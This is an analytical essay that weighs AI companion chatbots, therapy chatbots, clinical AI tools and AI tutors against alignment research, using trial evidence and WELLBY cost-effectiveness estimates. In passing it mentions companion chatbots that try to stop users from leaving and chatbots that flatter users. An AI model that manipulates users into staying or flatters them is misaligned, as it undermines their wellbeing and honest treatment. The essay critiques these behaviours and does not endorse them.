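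Weijers and Munn deny that friendship requires feelings. They imagine that Shelly and Sam both want their friend Charlie to succeed. When he does, Shelly is overjoyed, while Sam, who is depressed, feels much less. Sam may be just as good a friend. Weijers and Munn conclude that feelings are only a sign of what matters, which is that both sides mean well and that most of their interactions are rewarding. They believe people can already have such friendships with AI. Their example shows that a friend need not feel much, but it doesn't show that a friend can feel nothing. It is also unclear whether a chatbot has good intentions, or any intentions, when it tries to stop a user from saying goodbye.

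Danaher's other reply is more persuasive because it doesn't require the chatbot to care. Many relationships are worthwhile mainly because they are useful or pleasant. If your tennis partner had lied about his job and family, you could still have enjoyed the matches, whereas the same lies from your closest friend would be a betrayal. The widower can enjoy his evenings in the same way if he thinks of the chatbot as a tennis partner, but if he thinks of it as his closest friend, he is making a much more serious mistake.

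### When the alternative is nobody

In Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), Bloom describes an 80-year-old man with dementia who is difficult to talk to and whose family doesn't visit. A chatbot would talk to him for hours, even as he repeated himself. Bloom agrees that a real person has value that a chatbot lacks, but this man has no person to talk to. Even someone who thinks friendship is one of the most important goods could recommend the chatbot, since the man would be without a friend either way.

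The Sparrows object that asking older people to choose between robots and no carers misrepresents their options. Public money could pay for more human care, or a person could visit for a shorter time. They cite Australian figures from 1999 showing that older people living alone spent over 79% of their waking time by themselves. For some of them, the cleaner was a main source of conversation. The Sparrows expect care providers short of money to replace such workers with robots, whatever the designers intended. Danaher doubts that anyone will be forced to live with only machines for company. He thinks people are more likely to neglect elderly relatives because caring for them is uncomfortable, and that a robot's help could put relatives and the older person on more equal terms.

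Whether "a chatbot or nobody" is a fair description depends on who is choosing. A niece who lives abroad and can't visit tonight may face that choice. A council setting its annual budget doesn't, because it could pay for visits. The foundation doesn't either, because its trial offers phone calls from volunteers as the alternative. If the council cut the widower's visits because he had a chatbot, it would create the isolation that made the chatbot seem necessary.

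### Loneliness as a signal

Bloom was one of the four academics who praised empathic AI in 2024, but his 2025 essay is partly about what people would lose if it worked. He draws on the neuroscientist John Cacioppo, who described loneliness as a biological signal like hunger or pain. For most of human history, isolation was dangerous and made people less likely to leave descendants, so people evolved to find it painful. The pain pushes them to text a friend or turn up for brunch, and to ask what they are doing to drive others away and try harder. An AI companion could relieve the pain without ending the isolation, and if it also flattered its users, they would never learn that their stories were boring or that they owed someone an apology.

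Bloom worries most about the young. He makes an exception for people who can't act on the signal of loneliness, especially the elderly and the cognitively impaired. Their loneliness is needless suffering, and he thinks comforting them is humane.

The argument depends on relief weakening the motive to seek company, and the trials only partly support it. Guingrich and Graziano's Replika users at first wanted company more than the comparison group did. In the French trial, people saw less of their friends and family but became lonelier, so the chatbot hadn't suppressed their loneliness. Relief could still do harm by coming at the wrong moment. Suppose a student feels lonely at seven, when her flatmates are cooking. Ten minutes with a chatbot might keep her in her room, and by nine she would be lonely again with nobody in the kitchen.

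Unlike hunger, which doesn't put people off food, loneliness can also make people avoid the company they need, for example by making a neighbour's silence look like dislike. Someone who reacts this way loses less if a chatbot dulls their loneliness, and feeling calmer might make them readier to try the neighbour again.

The motive is therefore probably most valuable to people like Li's first-year students, who were surrounded by others looking for friends. It is of little use to someone with advanced dementia. But old age alone isn't enough to put a person in Bloom's exception. The widower can't get downstairs, but he can ring his sister, and loneliness may prompt him to. It may also prompt other people to act. His niece might visit if he tells her he is miserable, but might not if he tells her about a nice chat with his companion. Relieving loneliness could therefore leave a person with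 less company, even if he can do nothing about his loneliness himself.

### What a lower loneliness score is worth

The widower's score fell because he gave different answers to questions such as how often he lacks companionship. The score alone can't show whether he now counts the chatbot as a companion, has stopped wanting other people, or finds his evenings less painful.

A hedonist should give the two-point fall almost full weight if the widower also reports feeling better at random times of day. For someone who thinks wellbeing is getting what you want, the fall counts most if the widower would still want the companion after learning what it is and what else he could have. The Sparrows propose a similar test for robots in aged care, in which a representative group of older people would question roboticists and their critics, then vote. The Sparrows expect most proposed uses to fail.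 An objective-list theorist should treat the fall as evidence that the widower suffers less, but not that he has gained a friend, unless Weijers and Munn are right about what friendship requires. Asking about life satisfaction instead wouldn't remove the difficulty, since the deceived children in Nozick's example might rate their lives nine out of ten.

If Bloom is right, the same two points can also be worth different amounts to different people. They are a clear gain for a man with dementia and no visitors, but they could be a loss for a student who stays in more often, even by a hedonist's standards, because the friends she doesn't make might have given her years of pleasure. Their value to the widower depends on whether he still rings his sister and his niece still visits, so the foundation's team would need its count of calls and visits to interpret his score.

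## Other near-term uses of AI for wellbeing: therapy, clinics and schools

Someone can put present wellbeing first without defending AI companions. The foundation could turn down the companionship trial and still spend its $2 million on people alive today. It could fund a chatbot that treats depression, software that catches clinicians' mistakes, or a tutor for pupils who would otherwise have none. Researchers have tested all three in randomised trials, and whether they help doesn't depend on whether a machine can be a friend.

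### Therapy chatbots and waiting lists

Of these uses, therapy chatbots are the most like AI companions, because people talk to them about their troubles. But a therapy chatbot follows a method of treatment, and its users should eventually need it less. Heinz and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known trial, of a chatbot called Therabot. They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 used Therabot while the other 104 stayed on a waiting list.

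National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reviews the trial's results. Depression scores improved by 6.1 points among Therabot users and 2.6 among people on the waiting list, on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27 where a five-point fall counts as clinically meaningful. Anxiety and worries about weight also fell more with Therabot, by about 0.8 standard deviations. Four weeks later, after the daily reminders to use Therabot had stopped, the gap in depression was still 3.7 points. The trial tested Therabot under human supervision. Staff read its messages after it sent them, and stepped in 15 times over safety and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply.

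More than 40% of the 6.1-point improvement in the Therabot group would probably have happened anyway. Without the waiting-list group for comparison, Heinz and colleagues might have attributed all of it to Therabot.

But a waiting list can also make a treatment look better than it is. Therabot users knew they were getting help and had reason to expect to feel better. People on the list knew their turn would come, so some may have put off looking for help elsewhere. Suppose that Therabot's advice lowers depression scores by 1.5 points, that stopping every day to reflect lowers them by another point, and that hopeful users understate their symptoms by one more. The trial would show an advantage of 3.5 points, the same as if the advice alone had lowered scores by that much.

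An active control helps to separate these effects by giving the comparison group something else that takes time and might help, such as a self-help book. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review of chatbot studies, describes a trial in which the chatbot Woebot reduced depression by 0.44 SD more than an e-book did. In a separate pilot trial, a chatbot beat a waiting list by 0.98 SD. One would expect a larger effect against a waiting list, but the two trials differed in other ways too, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much waiting-list comparisons exaggerate the benefit. If both groups get a chatbot, researchers can also keep participants from knowing which treatment they have, as they did in a two-week trial of two versions of Woebot.

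Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list is still sensible for some decisions, because for patients on the list, the alternative to a chatbot is waiting. The head of one British mental health trust told the BBC that people were waiting more than a year for psychological therapy.

### Trials with stronger comparisons

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomised 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or nothing for three weeks. On one of two depression scales, the therapy chatbot reduced depression by 0.47 SD compared with nothing, and ChatGPT reduced it by 0.44 SD. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety or wellbeing. The difference between the two chatbots was close to zero, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate advantage for the therapy chatbot. Without the ChatGPT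 group, the trial would have made the therapy chatbot's special design look more important than it may be.

This result seems to conflict with the French trial, in which daily personal conversations with ordinary AI tools increased depressive feelings. The French trial was more than 80 times as large, so it deserves more weight. However, Kuta and colleagues asked participants for only nine conversations in three weeks, about whatever was bothering them. Perhaps talking to a chatbot helps when people have a few conversations about a problem, but not when it becomes a daily habit. A trial could test this by giving everyone the same chatbot and varying only how often they used it and what for.

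*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these therapy trials. The trial assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks with a chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy led by human therapists, or a waiting list. Kai reduced anxiety by about 2.2 points more than either alternative on a 21-point scale, and it also improved wellbeing more than both.

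*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (2026), which appears to analyse the same trial with 977 of the students, gives reasons for caution about concluding that the chatbot beat therapists. Anxiety fell by only 0.9 points among Kai's users but rose by about 1.2 points in both other groups, and that rise accounts for more than half of the gap. Group therapy did no better against anxiety than a waiting list, so it was a weak comparison. Each psychologist led a group of about 20 students, which left little time for any one student. On depression, Kai's small advantage over group therapy did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance.

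Three months after treatment ended, Kai's users were still less anxious than the other students, though only 64% of the students answered that survey. HCPLive identifies Shoshani, the lead researcher, as chief psychologist at Kai's maker. It is reassuring that an assistant with no ties to the company handled the randomisation, but a repeat of the study by an independent team would be more reassuring.

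Lonelier students gained more from Kai. Its estimated effect on anxiety was 2.9 points among very lonely students and 1.1 among the least lonely. The very lonely also spent about two hours a week with it, twice as long as the least lonely. But Shoshani and colleagues used loneliness only to predict who would benefit and did not report whether Kai reduced it, so students may have become less anxious without becoming less lonely.

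*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a smaller British trial that offered the chatbot Wysa to people waiting for therapy on the National Health Service. Of 625 people invited, 99 agreed to take part. The researchers randomised 76 and lost touch with 30. Depression improved by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. With so few people left, this result is weak evidence about whether Wysa works, but the low uptake suggests that patients waiting for therapy won't necessarily welcome a chatbot.

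### Checking clinicians' decisions in Nairobi

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, patients never see the AI. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship, provide most of the care. As an officer types up a visit, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o in the background. A green tick means it has found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer can ignore. The officer makes the final decision, but has to acknowledge a red alert before going on. A red alert might, for instance, flag an antibiotic that the patient doesn't need.

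*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when officers had it. That is one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18 visits. But when the clinics phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

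In a later, more rigorous trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers, who saw 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, which occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

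Reviewers did judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate more often when the officer had AI Consult. Decisions could improve without a visible benefit to patients, since most people who visit a clinic with a cough, for example, get better whatever the officer diagnoses or plans. One fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits is about 55 fewer per 1,000. If one diagnostic error in 20 leads to a treatment failure within two weeks, the tool would prevent about three failures per 1,000 patients, too few for this trial to detect. Some of the improvement may also be in the notes alone, if the tool prompted officers to record things they already knew.

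Officers often ignored the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but the officers fully followed it in only about 20% of cases. More persuasive alerts might therefore help more patients, but they would also make the tool's mistakes more dangerous, since the experts judged about 4% of the advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

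Two weeks may be too short to see some of the benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest. She credits AI Consult and says she would have missed the sound on any other day. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started the child on medication. If Njeri is right, the tool may have changed that child's life, but a missed heart defect might not have counted as a treatment failure within 14 days. This is only one case, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

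The tool's use of GPT-4o cost about $0.04 per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the full cost of running the system would be higher.

### After-school tutoring in Nigeria

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI tutor with first-year senior secondary pupils in public schools in Edo State, Nigeria. For six weeks, pupils practised English after school with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot running on GPT-4. According to the World Bank, which carried out the study, pupils had two sessions a week, and teachers introduced the topics and supervised.

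Pupils who had a place on the programme scored 0.31 SD higher on the final test than those who didn't. But the test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which pupils would pick up by taking part. The gain in English alone was 0.23 SD, which puts the average participant ahead of about 59% of the control group. That is a good result for about 12 sessions, especially since, according to The Decoder, many of the pupils had never used a computer. Participants also did better in exams in other subjects months later, and girls, who had started behind boys, made the largest gains.

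The control group makes this result hard to interpret, much as in the Therabot trial. Besides the chatbot, participants got extra English lessons, a computer and a teacher in the room. To find out what the chatbot added, researchers would have to run the same sessions with textbooks or ordinary software. In December 2025 the World Bank confirmed that its analysts could reproduce the published results from the original data. That makes a calculation error less likely, but it doesn't show that the programme would work in other schools.

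### How the three compare with companionship

The strongest study of each use measured a different outcome, so the sizes of the effects are not directly comparable:

| Use | Outcome | Size of effect | Duration | People reached | Who would pay | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy (Therabot) | Depression symptoms | 3.5 points more improvement than on a waiting list | 4 weeks, then 4 weeks' follow-up | 106 in the trial | Health services, insurers or patients | A bad reply to someone in crisis |
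| Clinics (Agweyu and colleagues) | Treatment failure | No significant difference; better recorded decisions | 14 days per patient | 16 clinics | The clinics | Bad advice, or officers who lose skills by relying on it |
| Schools (De Simone and colleagues) | English test scores | 0.23 SD | 6 weeks | Public schools in one state | Governments or donors | Pupils letting the chatbot do their thinking |
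| Companionship | Loneliness | Relief after a chat, but no lasting reduction in trials of two weeks or more | One session to 4 weeks | Hundreds of millions of sign-ups | Users, or companies seeking more users | Dependence and less human contact |

Companionship has by far the most users and the weakest evidence of a lasting benefit. Companion apps can spread without anyone's permission, whereas clinics and schools usually want some evidence before they adopt a tool. Companies have therefore had less reason to pay for trials of companionship.

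### Why a defined task is easier to test

An AI tutor's failures are easy to see. If a pupil still can't write an English sentence after being tutored, the tutoring hasn't worked, however much she enjoyed it. Physicians can similarly check a diagnosis against the patient's notes. An AI companion's benefits are harder to establish, because even a lower loneliness score is open to argument.

The effects of these uses are also easier to measure because the task ends. The pupils in Edo State sat their exams months after the programme, so any knowledge they showed was their own. Similarly, a researcher can ask a patient how she is three months after a course of therapy. Use of a companion has no planned end, so a researcher can't tell whether the widower has improved lastingly or just gets nightly relief unless the companion is taken away. If he feels better only while he has it, taking it away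 removes the benefit.

If a health service pays for each course of therapy, an end point can also remove the maker's incentive to keep people talking. The contract matters as much as the software, because the maker of a therapy app with monthly subscribers would have the same incentive as the maker of a companion app.

A defined task is easier to test, but that doesn't make it more valuable, and a test may still not show whether people are better off. The Penda trial had a clear task, a large sample and good measurements, yet its researchers couldn't tell whether patients benefited. They estimate that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. They also question which outcome to measure for a tool that deals with everything from rashes to malaria.

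A companion could have a defined task too. The foundation's team could give the widower a 12-week programme, rather than open-ended conversation, to help him ring his sister every Sunday and find one person who would visit. The team could count the calls and visits three months after the programme ended. The programme might disappoint a man who only wants to chat about cricket. But the idea has some support, because people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with an AI were more likely to go through with it.

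### A better case for present wellbeing

One argument for setting aside money for present wellbeing is that researchers can measure the effects of AI within months. This is truer of therapy and tutoring than of companionship, so evidence that AI companions leave people lonelier would not refute the wellbeing-first position. Its supporters could give up companions and still argue for the other uses.

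They would also have to give up some of their confidence. Therapy has the most direct evidence of better wellbeing, but most of that evidence comes from short trials, and few studies compare it with strong alternatives. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of studies of students, found none that ran for longer than about 16 weeks. Tutoring improves test scores, but it is unclear whether this makes people happier. AI Consult improves decisions, but nobody yet knows how much it improves health. Converting any of these gains into WELLBYs would require further assumptions.

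Good evidence that a tool works can also weaken the case for a donation. If AI Consult saves more on antibiotics than it costs to run, clinics should buy it without the foundation's help. The foundation could add more by paying for the trial that would show whether patients get better. But $2 million for 100,000 patients is only $20 each for recruitment and follow-up, so the foundation would probably need partners.

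A trustee who wants to do the most good for people now alive should find it easy to switch from companions to therapy or tutoring. Switching is harder for the trustee who would vote for the companionship trial because of what she owes a lonely widow. A tutor in Edo State would not help the widow, and a therapy chatbot may help her only if she is depressed or anxious as well as lonely. If this trustee wants to relieve loneliness itself, she still has to choose between the companion and the volunteer's phone call.

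## Comparing the two agendas in the same units

A trustee can compare an AI companion with a phone call by asking lonely people how they feel. To compare either with alignment research, she needs a unit that covers both loneliness and extinction risk. The usual candidate is the WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction for one person for a year. A woman whose satisfaction rises from 5 to 5.5 for two years gains one WELLBY. Nobody has measured most of the other numbers the comparison needs, so the trustee has to assume values for them and check which ones affect the result.

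### From a loneliness score to life satisfaction

Trials of companions usually report a change in loneliness in standard deviations (SD). Turning this into points of life satisfaction takes two more numbers:

gain in points = (fall in loneliness, in SD) × (rise in satisfaction, in SD, for each SD of loneliness removed) × (points in one SD of satisfaction)

This estimate assumes that a companion reduces lasting loneliness by 0.2 SD, which is what Masi and colleagues found for the average human-run remedy. If removing one SD of loneliness raises satisfaction by 0.5 SD, and one SD of satisfaction is 2 points, the gain is 0.2 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.2 points.

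The 0.5 is the most doubtful of these numbers, because depression may explain much of lonely people's dissatisfaction. Evaluators of mental health charities have a similar problem. The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, describes how these evaluators convert depression scores into life satisfaction using correlations between the two, and extrapolate how long the benefit lasts.

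In high-income countries, doubling someone's income goes with a rise of about 0.2 points, unemployment with a fall of about 0.5, and depression with a fall of 1.3, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *Living Review of WELLBY Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (2026). A gain of 0.2 points from a chatbot would therefore be remarkable.

### What $1,000 buys

At an assumed cost of $50 per user a year, $1,000 pays for 20 users. If the gain of 0.2 points lasts for that year, the money produces 4 WELLBYs, at $250 each. If the companion has no lasting effect, the money produces none, and if the companion lowers satisfaction by 0.05 points, the result is a loss of one WELLBY.

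To a government, $250 would be a bargain. The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* recommends a central value of £13,000 for one point of life satisfaction for a year. A donor who is willing to send money abroad can do much better, according to the estimates in the Happier Lives Institute's *How we vet charities*:

| Use of the money | WELLBYs per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Pure Earth (campaigning against lead in cosmetics in Ghana) | 105 |
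| Taimaka (treating malnourished infants) | 66 |
| Friendship Bench (talking therapy, mainly in Zimbabwe) | 49 |
| StrongMinds (group therapy, mainly in Uganda and Zambia) | 40 |
| GiveDirectly (cash for very poor people) | 7.6 |
| AI companion, with the assumed gain | 4 |
| AI companion, with no lasting effect | 0 |

StrongMinds spends about $45 on each person, close to the $50 assumed for the companion, but the institute credits it with 1.8 WELLBYs per person, compared with 0.2 for the companion. StrongMinds treats people with depression, who have more to gain than the average chatbot user. The institute also counts benefits to the rest of the household. A companion's effects on other people might be harmful. If a user stopped ringing two friends and each friend lost 0.05 points, half of the companion's benefit would disappear.

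The companion looks more competitive beside charities that bring people together in rich countries. The institute's chart lists Parkrun, which organises free weekly runs, at 4.9 WELLBYs per $1,000, and two community-building charities at 6.5 and 1.1. Alex Zhu is trying to set up a programme in Baltimore to welcome newcomers and introduce them to clubs and neighbours. Zhu guesses that it could reach 20,000 people in its first year for $225,000. At about $11 per person, an average gain of 0.045 points for a year would match the companion's cost-effectiveness. Zhu has not done a cost-effectiveness analysis and is asking for help with one.

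These figures differ greatly in reliability. The institute spent more than 1,000 hours on StrongMinds, and GiveWell, another charity evaluator, still disagreed with its assessment. In the institute's experience, estimates usually fall as researchers look more closely. The estimate of 4 WELLBYs for the companion comes from a few lines of multiplication, and the institute's review would exclude it as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

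### The risk reduction that would match it

For alignment, the trustee can start with what an extinction would cost the people now alive. There are about 8.2 billion of them. Assume that each would lose 40 years, and that each of those years would be 4 points better than neutral, the level at which living is no better or worse for someone than not living. The total is

8.2 billion × 40 × 4 ≈ 1.3 trillion WELLBYs

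This leaves out future generations, so the trustee can accept it whether she is a longtermist or takes a person-affecting view. She must still decide where the neutral point is on the wellbeing scale. The Happier Lives Institute's review omits charities that mainly save lives, partly because valuing extra years of life raises such philosophical problems. Any estimate of the value of alignment research has to address them, because the main purpose of that research is to prevent deaths.

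If $1 billion bought companions, it would produce 4 million WELLBYs. To do as much good, $1 billion of alignment research would have to reduce the probability of extinction by

4 million / 1.3 trillion ≈ 3 in a million

That would reduce a 5% risk to 4.9997%. Matching StrongMinds would require a reduction of 31 in a million, and matching Pure Earth 80 in a million. The $1 billion figure only sets the scale, since the institute thinks StrongMinds could use about $4 million more at present. With the foundation's $2 million, the alignment team would match the companion by reducing the risk by 6 in a billion.

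However, both of the foundation's applicants are proposing research, and the companionship trial would do most of its good by changing what other people pay for. Suppose the trial had a 10% chance of moving $50 million from useless companions to ones that produce 4 WELLBYs per $1,000. The expected gain would be 20,000 WELLBYs, or 10 per $1,000 spent on the trial. To match that, the alignment team would need to achieve about 8 in a million per $1 billion. A trial can therefore be a better buy than the product it tests, and it can be worth funding even if it will most likely find that the product doesn't work.

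### A design change for a billion users

A company can change how its chatbot behaves for every user at almost no cost. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and a small change, such as flattering them less, raises their average life satisfaction by 0.01 points. That would produce 12 million WELLBYs a year, three times as many as $1 billion spent on companions. It would do as much good as reducing the risk of extinction by about 9 in a million.

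The company could detect a gain of even 0.01 points. Using the formula that set the size of the foundation's trial, and without using people's earlier scores, it would need about 630,000 people in each group, so the whole experiment would include roughly one user in 1,000. If the company measured only how long people stayed, it might never discover a loss of the same size.

Adding up gains this small also raises a moral problem. On the assumptions used for extinction, saving one person's life is worth 40 × 4 = 160 WELLBYs, so the design change is worth as much as saving 75,000 lives. Few people would let 75,000 others die to make 1.2 billion users one hundredth of a point more satisfied. Someone who refuses that trade can still want the company to make the change, but shouldn't use the total to argue that it matters as much as preventing deaths.

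### Which assumptions reverse the ranking

To rank the two agendas, the trustee also has to assume how much risk $1 billion would remove. Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply 10 in a million (1% of a 0.1% risk). On that assumption, alignment research produces about 13 WELLBYs per $1,000, a little over three times as many as the companion. Changing any one of these inputs could make them equal:

| Input | Assumed | Value at which the two are equal |
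|---|---|---|
| Cost of the companion per user | $50 a year | $15 a year |
| Gain in life satisfaction | 0.2 points | 0.66 points |
| How long the gain lasts after one year's payment | 1 year | 3.3 years |
| Years each person would lose in a catastrophe | 40 | 12 |
| Satisfaction above neutral | 4 points | 1.2 points |
| Risk removed by $1 billion of alignment research | 10 in a million | 3 in a million |

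A cost of $15 is easy to imagine for a mass-market chatbot, but a gain of 0.66 points is harder to believe because it is larger than the loss associated with unemployment. The neutral point could also change the ranking. The calculation values each year at four points, which puts neutral at 1.5 if the average person's satisfaction is about 5.5. Someone who puts neutral at 4.5 would value each year at one point, and the companion would come out slightly ahead. A combination of smaller changes, such as a cost of $25 and a gain of 0.35 points, could also put the companion ahead.

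But if the companion has no lasting effect, as the longer trials suggest, alignment research does more good per dollar as long as it does any. On the assumptions in the table, StrongMinds, by contrast, does three times as much good per dollar as alignment research.

### Why nobody has measured the risk reduction

The last row of the table is the hardest to fill in. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, the forecaster NunoSempere (2026) points out that a randomised trial would require funding alignment in some copies of the world and not in others. Detecting a reduction in risk of 3 in a million, from 5% to 4.9997%, would take about 80 billion worlds in each group.

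Researchers can measure intermediate results instead. NunoSempere suggests comparing people who barely got into a research fellowship with people who barely missed out. That could show whether the fellowship produces more or better research, but researchers would still have to guess how much that research reduces the risk.

The foundation's alignment team would need several such guesses. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it finds a reliable test for hidden abilities, a 5% chance that developers then use the test, a 1% chance that they use it on a model that would otherwise have caused a catastrophe, and a 10% chance that the warning is enough to prevent it. Multiplying these gives a 5 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe, about 800 times what the team needs to match the companion with $2 million. If each guess is ten times too high, the chance falls to 0.5 in a billion, which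 is less than the team needs. Nobody could confidently rule out errors that large.

### Attempts to estimate it

In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) estimated the value of reducing extinction risk, counting only people alive at the time. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over a century, spread evenly over the years, and that $1 billion would remove 1% of one year's risk. Averaged over his ranges of inputs, $1 billion would reduce extinction risk by about 1.3 in a million, less than half the reduction needed to match the companion. He concluded that such work was a good buy compared with health care in rich countries, but probably not the best buy for someone who counts only the living.

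A commenter on his post also assumed that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk, but applied this to a 10% risk over 50 years. That would reduce the risk by 1,000 in a million, at a cost of $125 per life saved. The two estimates differ by a factor of almost 800, mainly because of the size of the risk the money is supposed to affect.

In a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, Laura Duffy modelled 12 scenarios for a $100 million project to reduce existential risk. In the most cautious scenario, the project lowers the risk by about 20 in a million per $1 billion. In the nine she did not dismiss as implausible, the reduction is as high as 720 in a million. When she counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years, a project had to lower the risk by about 150 in a million per $1 billion to do ten times as much good as malaria nets.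 Duffy chose the scenarios to cover a range of opinion, so they don't show that any actual project is that effective.

NunoSempere started from the whole field of AI safety instead of a single project. He guessed that the field had reduced existential risk by 0.01% to 2%. He also guessed that it had 300 to 10,000 people, who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and had worked for three to seven years on average. These ranges give a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion for each 0.01% of risk removed, with a median of about $27 million. SoGive, which commissioned the work some years before he published it, doubted several of the inputs.

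The average cost is much less informative than the median. NunoSempere's average is $94 billion for each 0.01% of risk removed, because the cost is enormous in a few simulations where the field achieves almost nothing. Averaging the risk removed per dollar in the same model gives about $7 million for each 0.01%. This second average is the right one for expected value, and a funder who mistakenly used the first would reject nearly every alignment grant.

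In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates how much the United States should spend. His baseline assumes a 1% risk, half of which can be removed, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the first $1 billion reduces the risk by only about 0.12 in a million. Yet he concludes that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade.

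Jones reaches such a large figure partly by valuing an American life at $10 million, but even at that value, the cost in his baseline seems to exceed the benefit. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000, given GDP of $85,000 per person. In the March 2025 version of his paper, this spending reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The model appears to count the benefit of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, and in a third of them the best amount to spend was zero, typically because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

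All of these estimates can be put on the same scale, using 1.3 trillion WELLBYs as the stake:

| Source of the assumption | Risk removed per $1 billion, in a million | WELLBYs per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, baseline | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Lewis | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Needed to match the companion | 3 | 4 |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 10 | 13 |
| Rethink Priorities, nine scenarios | 20 to 720 | 26 to 945 |
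| NunoSempere, AI safety research | 80 to 56,000 | 105 to 73,000 |

The top of NunoSempere's range could apply only to small grants, because spending $1 billion at that rate would remove more risk than he thinks the whole field has. Most of the estimates favour alignment over the companion, but their agreement is weak evidence because several of them come from the same small community and none is based on an observed reduction in risk.

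Some economists estimate what safety would be worth, which doesn't tell the foundation how much safety it can buy. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that if the risk were only 1%, a planner acting for everyone's benefit would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. NunoSempere explains the difference between value and price with his headphones. He values a good pair at $6,000 or more but wouldn't pay that, because he can get excellent ones for less than $500.

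### Objections to multiplying by tiny probabilities

Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a trillion lives. You think there is a one-in-a-billion chance he is telling the truth. Handing over the wallet would save 1,000 lives in expectation, so by that measure you should do it. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and critics say that a grant to reduce extinction risk by 6 in a billion is similar.

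The stranger's story is almost certainly false, whereas many AI researchers think the risk of catastrophe is several per cent. The 6 in a billion is small because the grant is small, just as one vote is very unlikely to decide an important election. This reply works only if alignment research as a whole substantially reduces the risk, because the grant's effect is a share of the whole field's effect.

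NunoSempere proposes a test that doesn't require a funder to give up expected value. He imagines humanity's largest possible effort, with 10 to 100 million people working for 5 to 50 years, reducing a risk from 100% to zero. That would cost roughly $3 billion for each 0.01% of risk removed. He would refuse to fund a project that costs more than that, because it could not solve the problem even if the whole world adopted it. Removing 3 in a million for $1 billion costs $33 billion for each 0.01%, so an alignment project could beat the companion and still fail this test. StrongMinds sets a similar standard, at a little over $3 billion for each 0.01%.

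Another objection is that a funder who picks the highest of several rough estimates will tend to pick the one with the largest error. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* notes that models with very different levels of uncertainty are hard to compare. One remedy is to adjust each estimate towards a typical value, with larger adjustments for less reliable estimates.

Suppose that a typical project produces 1 WELLBY per $1,000, and that about two-thirds of projects produce between 0.1 and 10. An estimate of 1,000 for an alignment project could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, while an estimate of 40 for a therapy charity could be wrong by a factor of 2. The standard statistical correction lowers the best guess for the alignment project from 1,000 to about 4, and for the charity from 40 to about 30. Their expected values are closer, at about 33 for the alignment project and 37 for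 the charity, because expected value includes the small chance that the alignment project is extraordinarily good. A funder could put either one ahead by slightly changing her uncertainty estimates.

Rethink Priorities found the same sensitivity to rare outcomes in a computer model that compares causes. When the model included a very long future, 150,000 simulations were too few to show reliably whether reducing existential risk did more good than harm on average. The result became stable only after billions of simulations. Counting only people alive today removes much of this problem, because at most 1.3 trillion WELLBYs are at stake, but it is still uncertain whether a project reduces the risk.

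Some donors also object to gambling with money that could certainly help someone. In Duffy's most cautious scenario, the project has an 80% chance of doing nothing, an 11% chance of reducing the risk and a 9% chance of increasing it. The project does good on average, but a donor even slightly averse to wasting her money or doing harm would prefer to do nothing. Under one mild form of this aversion, only one of Duffy's nine less implausible scenarios remained clearly worth funding, while malaria nets kept almost all their value.

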